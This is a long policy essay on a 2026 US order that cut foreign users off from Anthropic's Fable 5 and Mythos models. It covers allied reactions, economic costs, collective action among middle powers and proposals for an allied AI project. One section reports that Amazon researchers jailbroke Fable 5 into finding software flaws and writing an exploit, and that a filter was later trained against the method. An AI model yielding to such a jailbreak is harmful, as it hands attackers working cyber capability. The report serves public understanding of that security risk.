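Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet his letter also covered Britons and Canadians. The Commerce Department also wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't amount to receiving it. The government could answer that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. But the rules on foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled programs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

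An American company sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later. Doubts about the order's legality did little to help foreign users in the meantime, because Anthropic had obeyed it within hours.

### The jailbreak

The government's reason was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computing to it, had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the method could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military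 intelligence*. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the US government had strengthened its own defences.

Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. The company badly wanted its products back on sale, but if its results were right, the order did little to keep this ability from Chinese spies, who could download Kimi. The government lifted the order after Anthropic trained a new filter, which the company says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time.

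Some critics suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein mentions reports that officials had no plans to restrict other companies' comparable models. But two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic had also spent months telling people how dangerous Mythos was, and a security researcher quoted by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, argued that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

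### "Zero chance"

The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers suddenly lost tools they had built into their work. Fable 5 had been available to the public for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it much.

In cybersecurity, Europe may have lost the prospect of access more than a tool it was already using. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the bodies that lost access. But it also says Anthropic had been discussing access with ENISA a few days earlier, and Chatham House describes an offer to the EU that was still pending when the order was issued.

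Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance". Another official called exempting any country, even a G7 ally, "completely illogical", according to The Post's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). An exemption would also have been hard to apply, since Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were British.

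Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, avoided blaming Washington. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said, but he added that Canada would be at fault if it didn't diversify (Fortune, 2026). President Emmanuel Macron of France used that week's G7 summit, which he was hosting, to seek a way to get the models to Europe through "trusted partners" (Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026)). Allied representatives put the idea to Lutnick over dinner, but The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports no agreement. France also cited the cut-off when it announced it would replace the American data company Palantir with a French supplier, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

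The EU's leaders were quieter. Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) says they avoided a fuss at the summit and called for closer cooperation with the United States. The head of the French AI company Mistral, who attended the lunch on AI, said nobody had addressed the suspension "head-on". Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the following week, while Fable 5 was still off, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, but an EU spokesman insisted that European laws were "not up for negotiation". The EU's restraint may have been good diplomacy, since access came back within three weeks. But a government afraid of losing access for longer would probably have acted much the same.

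### Whether alliance counted

The 12 June order applied regardless of whether a country was a democracy or an American ally. It covered a Danish nurse as well as a Russian officer. Even the UAE, which had tied its AI plans to Washington, lost access. When the government relaxed the order for Mythos 5 on 26 June, it selected only American organisations for access, and allies had to keep waiting.

Being an ally has helped more when officials had time to write a list of countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration named favoured destinations for advanced chips, and JD Supra lists 17 besides the United States. All were democracies and most were treaty allies, but the list left out Poland, a democracy and NATO member. The June order, issued three days after the models' release, restricted every foreign country alike. Allies therefore can't count on special treatment in an emergency, when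 they would want it most.

The strongest reply is that Washington didn't ask its allies for anything. Coercion requires a demand, and Britain couldn't have restored access by dropping its digital tax. The US government made its demands of Anthropic, which promised it earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. The episode is therefore weak evidence about American intentions towards Britain, but much better evidence of what Washington can do, and the Commerce Department still has the power to withdraw access. Good intentions wouldn't necessarily protect an ally either. Congress cut Britain off from atomic information with the McMahon Act in 1946, without meaning to harm it.

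The order ended quickly partly because it also hurt Americans, who had lost access to the models too. It even barred foreign researchers at Anthropic from using the models they were developing. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to relent. Four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence and legal authority.

Foreign users therefore had American support only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from American users. That may change. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals, and the list of 26 June showed that the government could restore access to chosen Americans first. If a future order exempted American customers, fewer people in Washington would have a reason to oppose it.

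### Models, clouds, chips and updates

A model that runs on its maker's servers is only one of the things Washington can withhold.

| What Washington withholds | How soon it hurts | What happens if Washington relents | Substitutes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | Within hours | They work again at once | Good: rival models, or open-weight ones some months behind |
| Cloud services | Within hours | Service returns, but hospitals or banks may have stopped working | Poor: moving a large organisation takes months or years |
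| Software updates | Over weeks or months | Updates resume, but hackers may already have got in | Poor, except for open-source software |
| New chips | Over months or years | Deliveries resume, but the buyer has lost time | Few: Chinese chips are scarcer and less efficient |

Cloud services are the most dangerous of these to lose suddenly, because they hold an organisation's files and run its payments and email. The Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself.

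Withholding chips works more slowly, since the ones a country already has keep running, but it is easier to enforce. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, because inspectors can track chips by serial number but can't track software that way. A hosted model is software, but the servers it runs on are a physical chokepoint.

An open-weight model has no such chokepoint once people have downloaded it. Washington could stop an American company from releasing a new open-weight model but would struggle to recall one already released. According to the Harvard Law Review, the export rules also exempt software that has already spread widely.

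Keeping the servers in Europe wouldn't by itself protect access to a hosted model. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) calls for Europe to build data centres, partly to gain influence over American AI companies that need computing power. A reader replied that Washington controls the company, wherever its computers are. The June order supports the reader's point, since a Fable 5 customer in Frankfurt would have lost access even if the model had been running in the same city.

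### The price of 19 days

In a cut-off, a country loses roughly its annual output, times the share of the year the cut-off lasts, times the fraction by which the missing model would raise output compared with the best substitute. In June the substitutes were good. Shamir considered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Fable 5, and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 stayed available.

Suppose Fable 5 would have raised British output by 0.1% compared with those substitutes. Britain produces about £3 trillion a year, so 19 days without it would have cost £3 trillion × 19/365 × 0.001, or about £160 million. A 0.1% gain is almost certainly too high an estimate for a model that had been on sale for three days. With a 0.01% gain, the cost would have been about £16 million.

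A single company might have noticed the cut-off more. It covered 12 full working days. If 100 developers who each cost £400 a day were 5% less productive with Opus 4.8, their employer lost £24,000, plus the time it took to switch. This estimate leaves out security, where one flaw that nobody found in time could cost more than all the other losses combined.

A longer cut-off could be far worse. Losing 5% of its output for a year would cost Britain £150 billion, nearly a thousand times the £160 million. Most of the increase comes from the assumed 5% loss, which would require much better American models, poorer substitutes, or an economy reorganised around the models. Shamir notes that European governments haven't yet built the models deeply into their administration. Key (2026), in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, worries about a more gradual loss, in which frequent blocks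 keep British technology firms slightly behind their American rivals.

A threat might work even if the potential loss were far below 5% of output. At 0.1%, a permanent cut-off would still cost Britain £3 billion a year, and after about 97 days the loss would exceed the £800 million that the digital tax raises annually. Lost output isn't the same as lost tax revenue, and a government that gave in would have to expect another demand. Still, ministers would struggle to explain to companies why the tax was worth it.

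Such a threat would work only if it covered all the American suppliers, because customers who lost only Claude could switch to ChatGPT. Ideally, the threat would also spare American users. Britain would have to believe that giving in would restore its access. American policy in June wasn't reassuring, since Washington changed its rules twice in the 18 days after the first letter.

Using this leverage also weakens it. After the June order, even American companies hurried to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware. Brookings argued that the embargo undermined the administration's effort to export American AI. Washington would have the most leverage over customers who had felt safe depending on American technology for years, and the June order made them feel less safe.

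### Permission by December

On 26 June, the day some Americans got Mythos 5 back, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that officials cleared it for general release on 8 July. In August, officials completed a framework under which companies voluntarily submit their most capable models for testing before release. The executive order behind the framework says it creates no mandatory licensing. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, argues that after June no company could treat a government request as optional. Because officials didn't publish the framework, foreign governments can't read the rules that may decide when they get a model.

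In November Washington turned to chips that companies in other countries rent out. BIS (2026), the bureau responsible for export controls, says it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also covers chips that a data centre already has, if it later starts renting them to such customers.

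So a Malaysian company that owns its chips outright may need American permission to choose its customers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is much closer to coercion than anything in June, because it combines a demand with a threat. Washington is targeting China, but it is putting pressure on companies in countries that may have no quarrel with China.

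The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts companies based in the United States. An American company in São Paulo can therefore import chips more easily than its Brazilian competitor. The UAE had won easier access to AI chips in July even though, unlike Brazil, it is not a democracy, so Washington evidently wasn't deciding access by whether a country was democratic. Washington cited the risk that chips would end up in China, and the UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties there.

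Allies have regained access to American models, but only in ways that Washington can reverse. Foreign customers can again buy Anthropic's best public model, now Fable 5.2. Axios reported in July that Anthropic and the government were continuing a plan to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks, but by then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA couldn't use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Britain's AI Security Institute hadn't tested that version before its release.

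## Could the other democracies act together in time?

When the US government cut foreigners off from two AI models in June 2026, the British government asked it to exempt Britain. An exemption would not have helped Canada or Japan. Governments had also negotiated separately over tariffs. After President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world in April 2025, Britain made a deal with him in May, and Japan, the European Union (EU) and South Korea each made their own in July. Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea $350 billion, much of it as loans and guarantees.

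They might have got better terms by bargaining together. But they faced a collective action problem, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each can do better by leaving the effort to others.

### Two countries and a private deal

Suppose the United States demands a say over which customers Dutch and Korean chip suppliers may serve. Each country can resist or accept in return for favours such as lower tariffs. In this invented example, each cell lists the Netherlands' gain or loss first, then Korea's.

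| | South Korea resists | South Korea makes a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands resists | 3, 3 | −2, 4 |
| Netherlands makes a deal | 4, −2 | 1, 1 |

If South Korea resists, the Netherlands gets 3 points by resisting too but 4 by making a deal. If South Korea makes a deal, the Netherlands loses 2 points by resisting alone but gains 1 by making a deal as well. So the Netherlands does better with a deal either way. South Korea is in the same position, so both make deals and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by resisting together.

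A deposit could change this. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht proposes that the members of an allied AI project commit most of their money, staff and computing power at the start, so that a defector can't take them back. Suppose a country that made a private deal would forfeit 2 points. If the other country resisted, the deal would then be worth only 2 points, less than the 3 each would get by resisting together. But if South Korea were going to make a deal anyway, the Netherlands would still lose less by making one too. If p is the chance that South Korea holds out, the Netherlands should resist only if 3p − 2(1 − p) is greater than 2p − (1 − p), so p must be above 50%.

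A deposit of more than 3 points would remove the need for trust, but Washington can raise its offer. If its private deals were worth 2 points more, the deposit would have to exceed 5 points.

Larger groups are also harder to hold together when every member is needed. Suppose an embargo needs the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, and each is 80% likely to hold out, independently of the others. The chance that all three hold out is 0.8^3, or about 51%. Because they decide independently, they are unlikely to all give in, but they are also less likely to all hold out than if they tended to decide alike. A coalition is much more likely to keep enough members if it doesn't need all of them. With ten members who are each 80% likely to hold out, the chance of keeping all ten is 11%, but the chance of keeping at least seven is 88%.

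### What outsiders could withhold

Other countries control several things that American AI companies need. Nobody has withheld them from the United States on a large scale, so the times below are rough estimates based on how long it takes to make chips and build factories.

| What they could withhold | How soon it would hurt American AI | Cost to the owner | How soon America could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
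| Dutch lithography machines | Weeks or months for repairs and spare parts; a year or more for new machines | ASML's sales, and perhaps the American parts it needs | Probably about ten years |
| Korean memory | A few months, as stocks ran out | Much of the industry's sales, and perhaps American military protection | Partly at once, from the American company Micron; three years or more for the rest |
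| Taiwanese chipmaking | A few months at most | Most of TSMC's sales, and American help against China | Partly at once, from Arizona; five years or more for the rest |
| Data-centre sites | Hours if a host closed a working site; a year or two if it refused new ones | Investment, and service for its own users | Months to a few years, by building elsewhere |
| Markets | Weeks or months, as sales fell | Its companies would lose the best AI | Slowly, unless American demand grew very fast |
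| Investment | Days if it sold shares; months if it stopped new projects | Losses on whatever it sold | Quickly, if other investors bought |

A chip embargo would leave American data centres with the chips they already had. It would therefore matter a great deal if the United States needed several more years of construction, but very little if it were months from superintelligence.

The Netherlands would also have trouble limiting its embargo to the United States. Most of the ASML machines that make Nvidia's best chips are in Taiwan, so the Dutch would have to stop supplying TSMC, which also makes chips for Europe. ASML builds part of its light source in San Diego, and Washington could retaliate by cutting off that supply. But the machines would be very hard to copy. ASML took about 13 years to get from its first prototypes in 2006 to machines used in mass production, though advanced AI might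 shorten that considerably.

Taiwan could do the most damage, but it relies on American weapons to deter China, so it is badly placed to threaten anyone in Washington. Its advantage is also shrinking, because TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024, although most of its advanced capacity is still in Taiwan. South Korea is also badly placed to make threats, because about 28,500 American troops help defend it.

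The blogger guywj argues in *The Future’s Not Set* that ASML has given Europe almost no leverage, because the United States can retaliate over security, finance or trade. China has done better with rare earths, which manufacturers need for the magnets in cars and weapons. It announced strict new export controls on them in October 2025. Three weeks later, as part of a wider truce, the United States halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods and suspended an export rule for a year, while China suspended the new controls. A coalition of American allies might control supplies that are just as important, but most of its members would still need American protection.

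Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises against using these supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation allies want to avoid. It recommends instead making it more visible how much each side depends on the other, as a reason for restraint.

### Data centres in return for access

The least confrontational bargain is for a country to host data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access to their models. The host needs land, electricity, permits and a lot of money. Davidson, writing for Forethought, wants the guarantee to include the same commercial terms that American companies get and comparable access for the host's armed forces. He also suggests that middle powers buy large stakes in AI companies, once those companies go public, in return for access.

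Leicht favours contracts with the companies over treaties with the American government, since an unrelated quarrel could easily derail a treaty. A company with billions of dollars invested in French data centres would also have its own reasons to lobby against cutting France off. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht argues that alliances need "hard leverage and mutual dependency" because neither shared values nor strategic logic has kept them stable.

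Washington would probably welcome the extra computing power but resist a guarantee that limited its export controls. The main objection is that no contract lets an American company disobey American law. A data centre in France could be closed if France lost access, but the company might move the work to Spain. The threat would be much stronger if every European host put the same clause in its contracts, but getting them all to do so is another collective action problem.

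### An allied frontier model

Leicht thinks allied democracies would need a frontier model of their own if access to American models became too unreliable. He estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years. He describes many of the figures behind the estimate as guesses, but they add up to roughly that total.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
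| Subsidies and payments to limit opposition at home | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies' teams and technology | $25 billion |
| Renting computers and taking over public ones in the meantime | $25 billion |
| Energy and electricity grids | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely members. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because of their ties to Washington. The likely members produce about $25 trillion a year, so spending $125 billion a year would take 0.5% of their output. Leicht thinks the project could release a frontier model about two years after its launch if things went well. He has said that every six months of delay would add roughly $100 billion to the price.

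Washington could refuse export licences for the roughly 3 million advanced Nvidia chips the project needs. It could also offer individual members data centres and exemptions from export controls if they left the coalition. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would respond to a chip ban by restricting supplies that American chipmaking depends on, such as lithography machines. That would give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby for the coalition. But the members he expects do not include South Korea or Taiwan, so the shield would depend largely on ASML's machines. The shield would also commit the coalition's best bargaining asset to a single project.

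Money is an even bigger obstacle. Leicht doesn't expect conservative finance ministries to stake their credibility on a technical bet, and concludes that "in the real world, none of this will happen". He also rejects a cheaper project that stays a few months behind the leaders. He argues that if Washington withheld the best models, a follower couldn't study them closely enough to copy them, and if it didn't, importing them would be cheaper. This seems too strict, because a slightly older model could still keep hospitals and ministries running through a temporary cut-off. However, a Chinese open-weight model could also do this at almost no cost.

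*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues, more optimistically, that if countries pooled their existing, planned and readily available computing power, they would probably have enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, though keeping up would take much more investment.

Guywj suggests that middle powers first pool the bottlenecks they control and bargain for access to American models. Like Leicht's coalition, this one could fail if Washington made separate deals with its members, but trying it would cost far less than $500 billion. If the coalition held, its members could build the model later. However, an early threat could prompt the United States to replace the bottlenecks sooner, leaving the later project unprotected.

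### Choosing a superpower

Davidson wants middle powers to support the United States against China as long as they get frontier AI in return. If Washington refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. The threat could work only if China had AI good enough to replace America's and was willing to share it. Washington would probably try to block the sales with its export rules, which Brookings notes reach some foreign equipment made with American technology. It could also withdraw military protection.

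The threat is hard to believe when it comes from the countries with the most to sell. China is the main military danger to Taiwan and one of the main ones to Japan, so carrying out the threat could leave both worse off than giving in to Washington. Brazil could make the threat more convincingly but has no comparable chip industry. If enough countries carried it out, they might give China the dominance they had feared the United States would get. A threat to use China as a second AI supplier would be weaker but much more believable.

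A country could also align itself fully with one superpower. Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, expects middle powers to need a patron if both superpowers restrict access to their best models. These countries would have to be useful enough that losing them would hurt the patron, and secure enough that the technology wouldn't leak. Chatham House recommends that aligned countries put in writing what access they get and when the superpower may suspend it, and that they keep enough experts at home to be able to leave the arrangement. Its example is the UAE, which bargained with money and energy.

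The Americans would welcome such an ally but might limit its other partnerships. Pax Silica, the American-led agreement on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including the EU, Japan and South Korea. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, obtained by Reuters in August, that would bar members from also joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese organisation, but the wording could also cover an independent project by American allies. Reuters couldn't determine whether the State Department would send the letter.

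The strongest objection to aligning with the United States is that an ally can do little if Washington changes its mind. Aligning with China has the same weakness. Leicht also warns that a country could choose cheaper Chinese AI just before more advanced American AI became essential to its security.

### Letting allies destroy American data centres

Davidson's most drastic idea, which he credits to the AI Futures Project, is for a late stage when the United States is close to superintelligence. By then it might no longer need allied chips, and could break its promise of access without much harm to itself. He suggests that allies demand kill switches on American data centres, or that the United States put them somewhere easy to attack, such as in space. The allies could then destroy the data centres if the United States withdrew access.

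Data centres are vulnerable to attack. *AI Sovereignty* cites Iran's drone attacks on them as an example of how countries can weaken a rival's AI. But Davidson's plan would need American consent, reliable weapons and a way to check for hidden data centres. Washington would almost certainly refuse today, and would have even less reason to agree once it no longer needed allied chips. The allies would therefore have to get the agreement early, while the threat it guards against still seemed remote.

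Even with an agreement, using the switch could start a war with a nuclear power and shut down hospitals in both countries. Hackers might use the switch first. The Americans could also copy their models to a secret site in advance, then withdraw access with little to fear.

### Settling for partial control

Chatham House and Brookings both regard full independence in AI as unattainable for middle powers. Chatham House suggests other strategies, including hedging and specialising. Hedging requires experts who can make American, European and Chinese systems work together, and it may make all three suppliers suspicious. Specialising works only if a country keeps what it builds, but Britain, for example, let Google buy DeepMind, now one of the leading AI developers, for a little over $500 million in 2014.

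Brookings proposes that member countries concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where American companies have less of a head start. China is already strong in this area and accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so Brookings advises against competing on price. Members would instead sell to customers who care more about a supplier's security and legal jurisdiction than about cost. They would get access to shared facilities in proportion to what they contributed. A large majority could take major decisions, so no single government could block them to get better terms.

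Governments could pay for much of this as customers. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction. They could redirect one per cent of that, or €20 billion a year, without a new EU budget or treaty. Even so, Brookings expects some American pressure, such as conditions on chip licences or threats over security. It also admits that its plan would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most likely European and national sources could provide only tens of billions.

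Partial control wouldn't protect a country against a decisive American lead. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and so depends on American export policy. But a half-finished scheme for partial control would still be useful, unlike a half-finished version of Leicht's project. For example, a hospital that can switch suppliers is better off even if no other country joins the scheme.

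### What governments have paid for and signed

On 2 December 2026, seven European countries launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research laboratory that the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) calls historic. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports over €1 billion in initial public and private funding and a start in the second quarter of 2027. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report, puts the laboratory's computing power at 100 million GPU-hours a year. About 11,400 chips running continuously would provide that much, or roughly one chip for every 260 in Leicht's plan.

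Much more public money is available for AI "gigafactories", which are large data centres for companies, researchers and public bodies. According to The Decoder, 18 EU countries are taking part, and up to €10 billion of public money is meant to attract at least €20 billion of private investment. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, all American chip companies. ERA Portal Austria (2026) says applications closed on 12 November, with decisions due by early 2027. Brookings doesn't expect the first sites to operate until about mid-2028, more than three years after the EU announced the programme.

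Smaller schemes support individual teams. SPRIND, the German government's innovation agency, is spending €125 million on a competition that will choose up to three winners in autumn 2028. An EU competition offers its winner up to 2.5% of the capacity of Europe's shared supercomputers for one year, according to FCT, Portugal's science foundation.

Together, the laboratory, the public money for gigafactories and the German competition come to about €11 billion, or $13 billion. That is less than 3% of Leicht's estimate, and most of it isn't for building a frontier model. Private plans can be much larger. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* that the Japanese investor SoftBank may spend up to €75 billion on French data centres. But SoftBank could change its plans without asking any parliament.

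Joint statements have been more ambitious. At Davos in January, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for closer coordination against economic coercion and received a standing ovation, according to the University of Bath's *The UK and Canada*. In September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible new international body. Britain, France and Japan did not sign, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) affirmed a "common responsibility" to make AI safe and widely available.

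These statements don't commit any country to share its computing power or retaliate if an ally loses access to AI. The G7 summit in June produced no binding commitments on AI either (Constantin, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, 2026). Britain's position shows why a stronger promise would be hard to make. Its technology secretary said in April that Britain would work with other middle powers on AI security, but that nobody should see this as weakening its relationship with the United States (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

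### Elections, treaties and trust

Democratic procedures account for some of the delay. The EU's long-term budget needs the consent of all 27 governments, and changes to its revenue also need national ratification. The EU and Canada signed a trade agreement in 2016, after the Belgian region of Wallonia had held it up. Most of it took effect provisionally in 2017, but several national parliaments still hadn't ratified it by 2025.

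Under a 2023 EU law on economic coercion, no single country can veto a response, because 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population can approve one. But the Commission can take about four months to examine a case, and ministers then have another eight to ten weeks to decide, while the June withdrawal was over in 19 days.

Changes of government make partners less predictable. ECFR's *Middle powerhouse* quotes Andy Burnham's remark that he was the sixth person in ten years to become British prime minister. In the Dutch and Korean example, the Netherlands needed to be more than 50% sure that South Korea would hold out. Suppose each Korean election had a one-in-three chance of producing a government that would make a private deal. After two elections, the chance that South Korea was still holding out would be (2/3)^2, or 44%, so the Netherlands would do better to make its own deal.

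Democracies can move quickly when enough parties agree. In March 2025, the outgoing German Bundestag voted to change the constitution to allow €500 billion of borrowing for infrastructure, two weeks after party leaders proposed it. Germany alone approved roughly the amount Leicht wants from a whole coalition, though it will spend the money over twelve years.

Democracies also have advantages as long-term partners. Their budgets are public, so Canada can check whether Germany has paid its share, and a government that wants to leave a ratified treaty has to do so openly. Airbus, the European aircraft maker, is an encouraging precedent. The partnership survived many changes of government. When Britain pulled out in 1969, France and West Germany carried on, and Britain rejoined ten years later. Brookings credits Airbus's success partly to binding orders from its first customers and a company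 responsible for delivering the aircraft. But Airbus took about three decades to deliver more airliners than Boeing, which it first did in 2003, and a coalition facing very fast AI progress wouldn't have that long.

Democracy therefore probably slows a coalition at first but makes it more durable once its members have ratified and paid for an agreement. In a separate report, Chatham House (2026) considers international coordination on AI close to impossible for now, and urges governments and companies to prepare for a crisis that might make it possible. Preparation helped in the Greenland dispute, when the EU could threaten tariffs within days because it had drawn up the list the year before. Democracies that wanted to resist a future AI cut-off could similarly agree in advance on what each would withhold and what a member would forfeit by making a separate deal.
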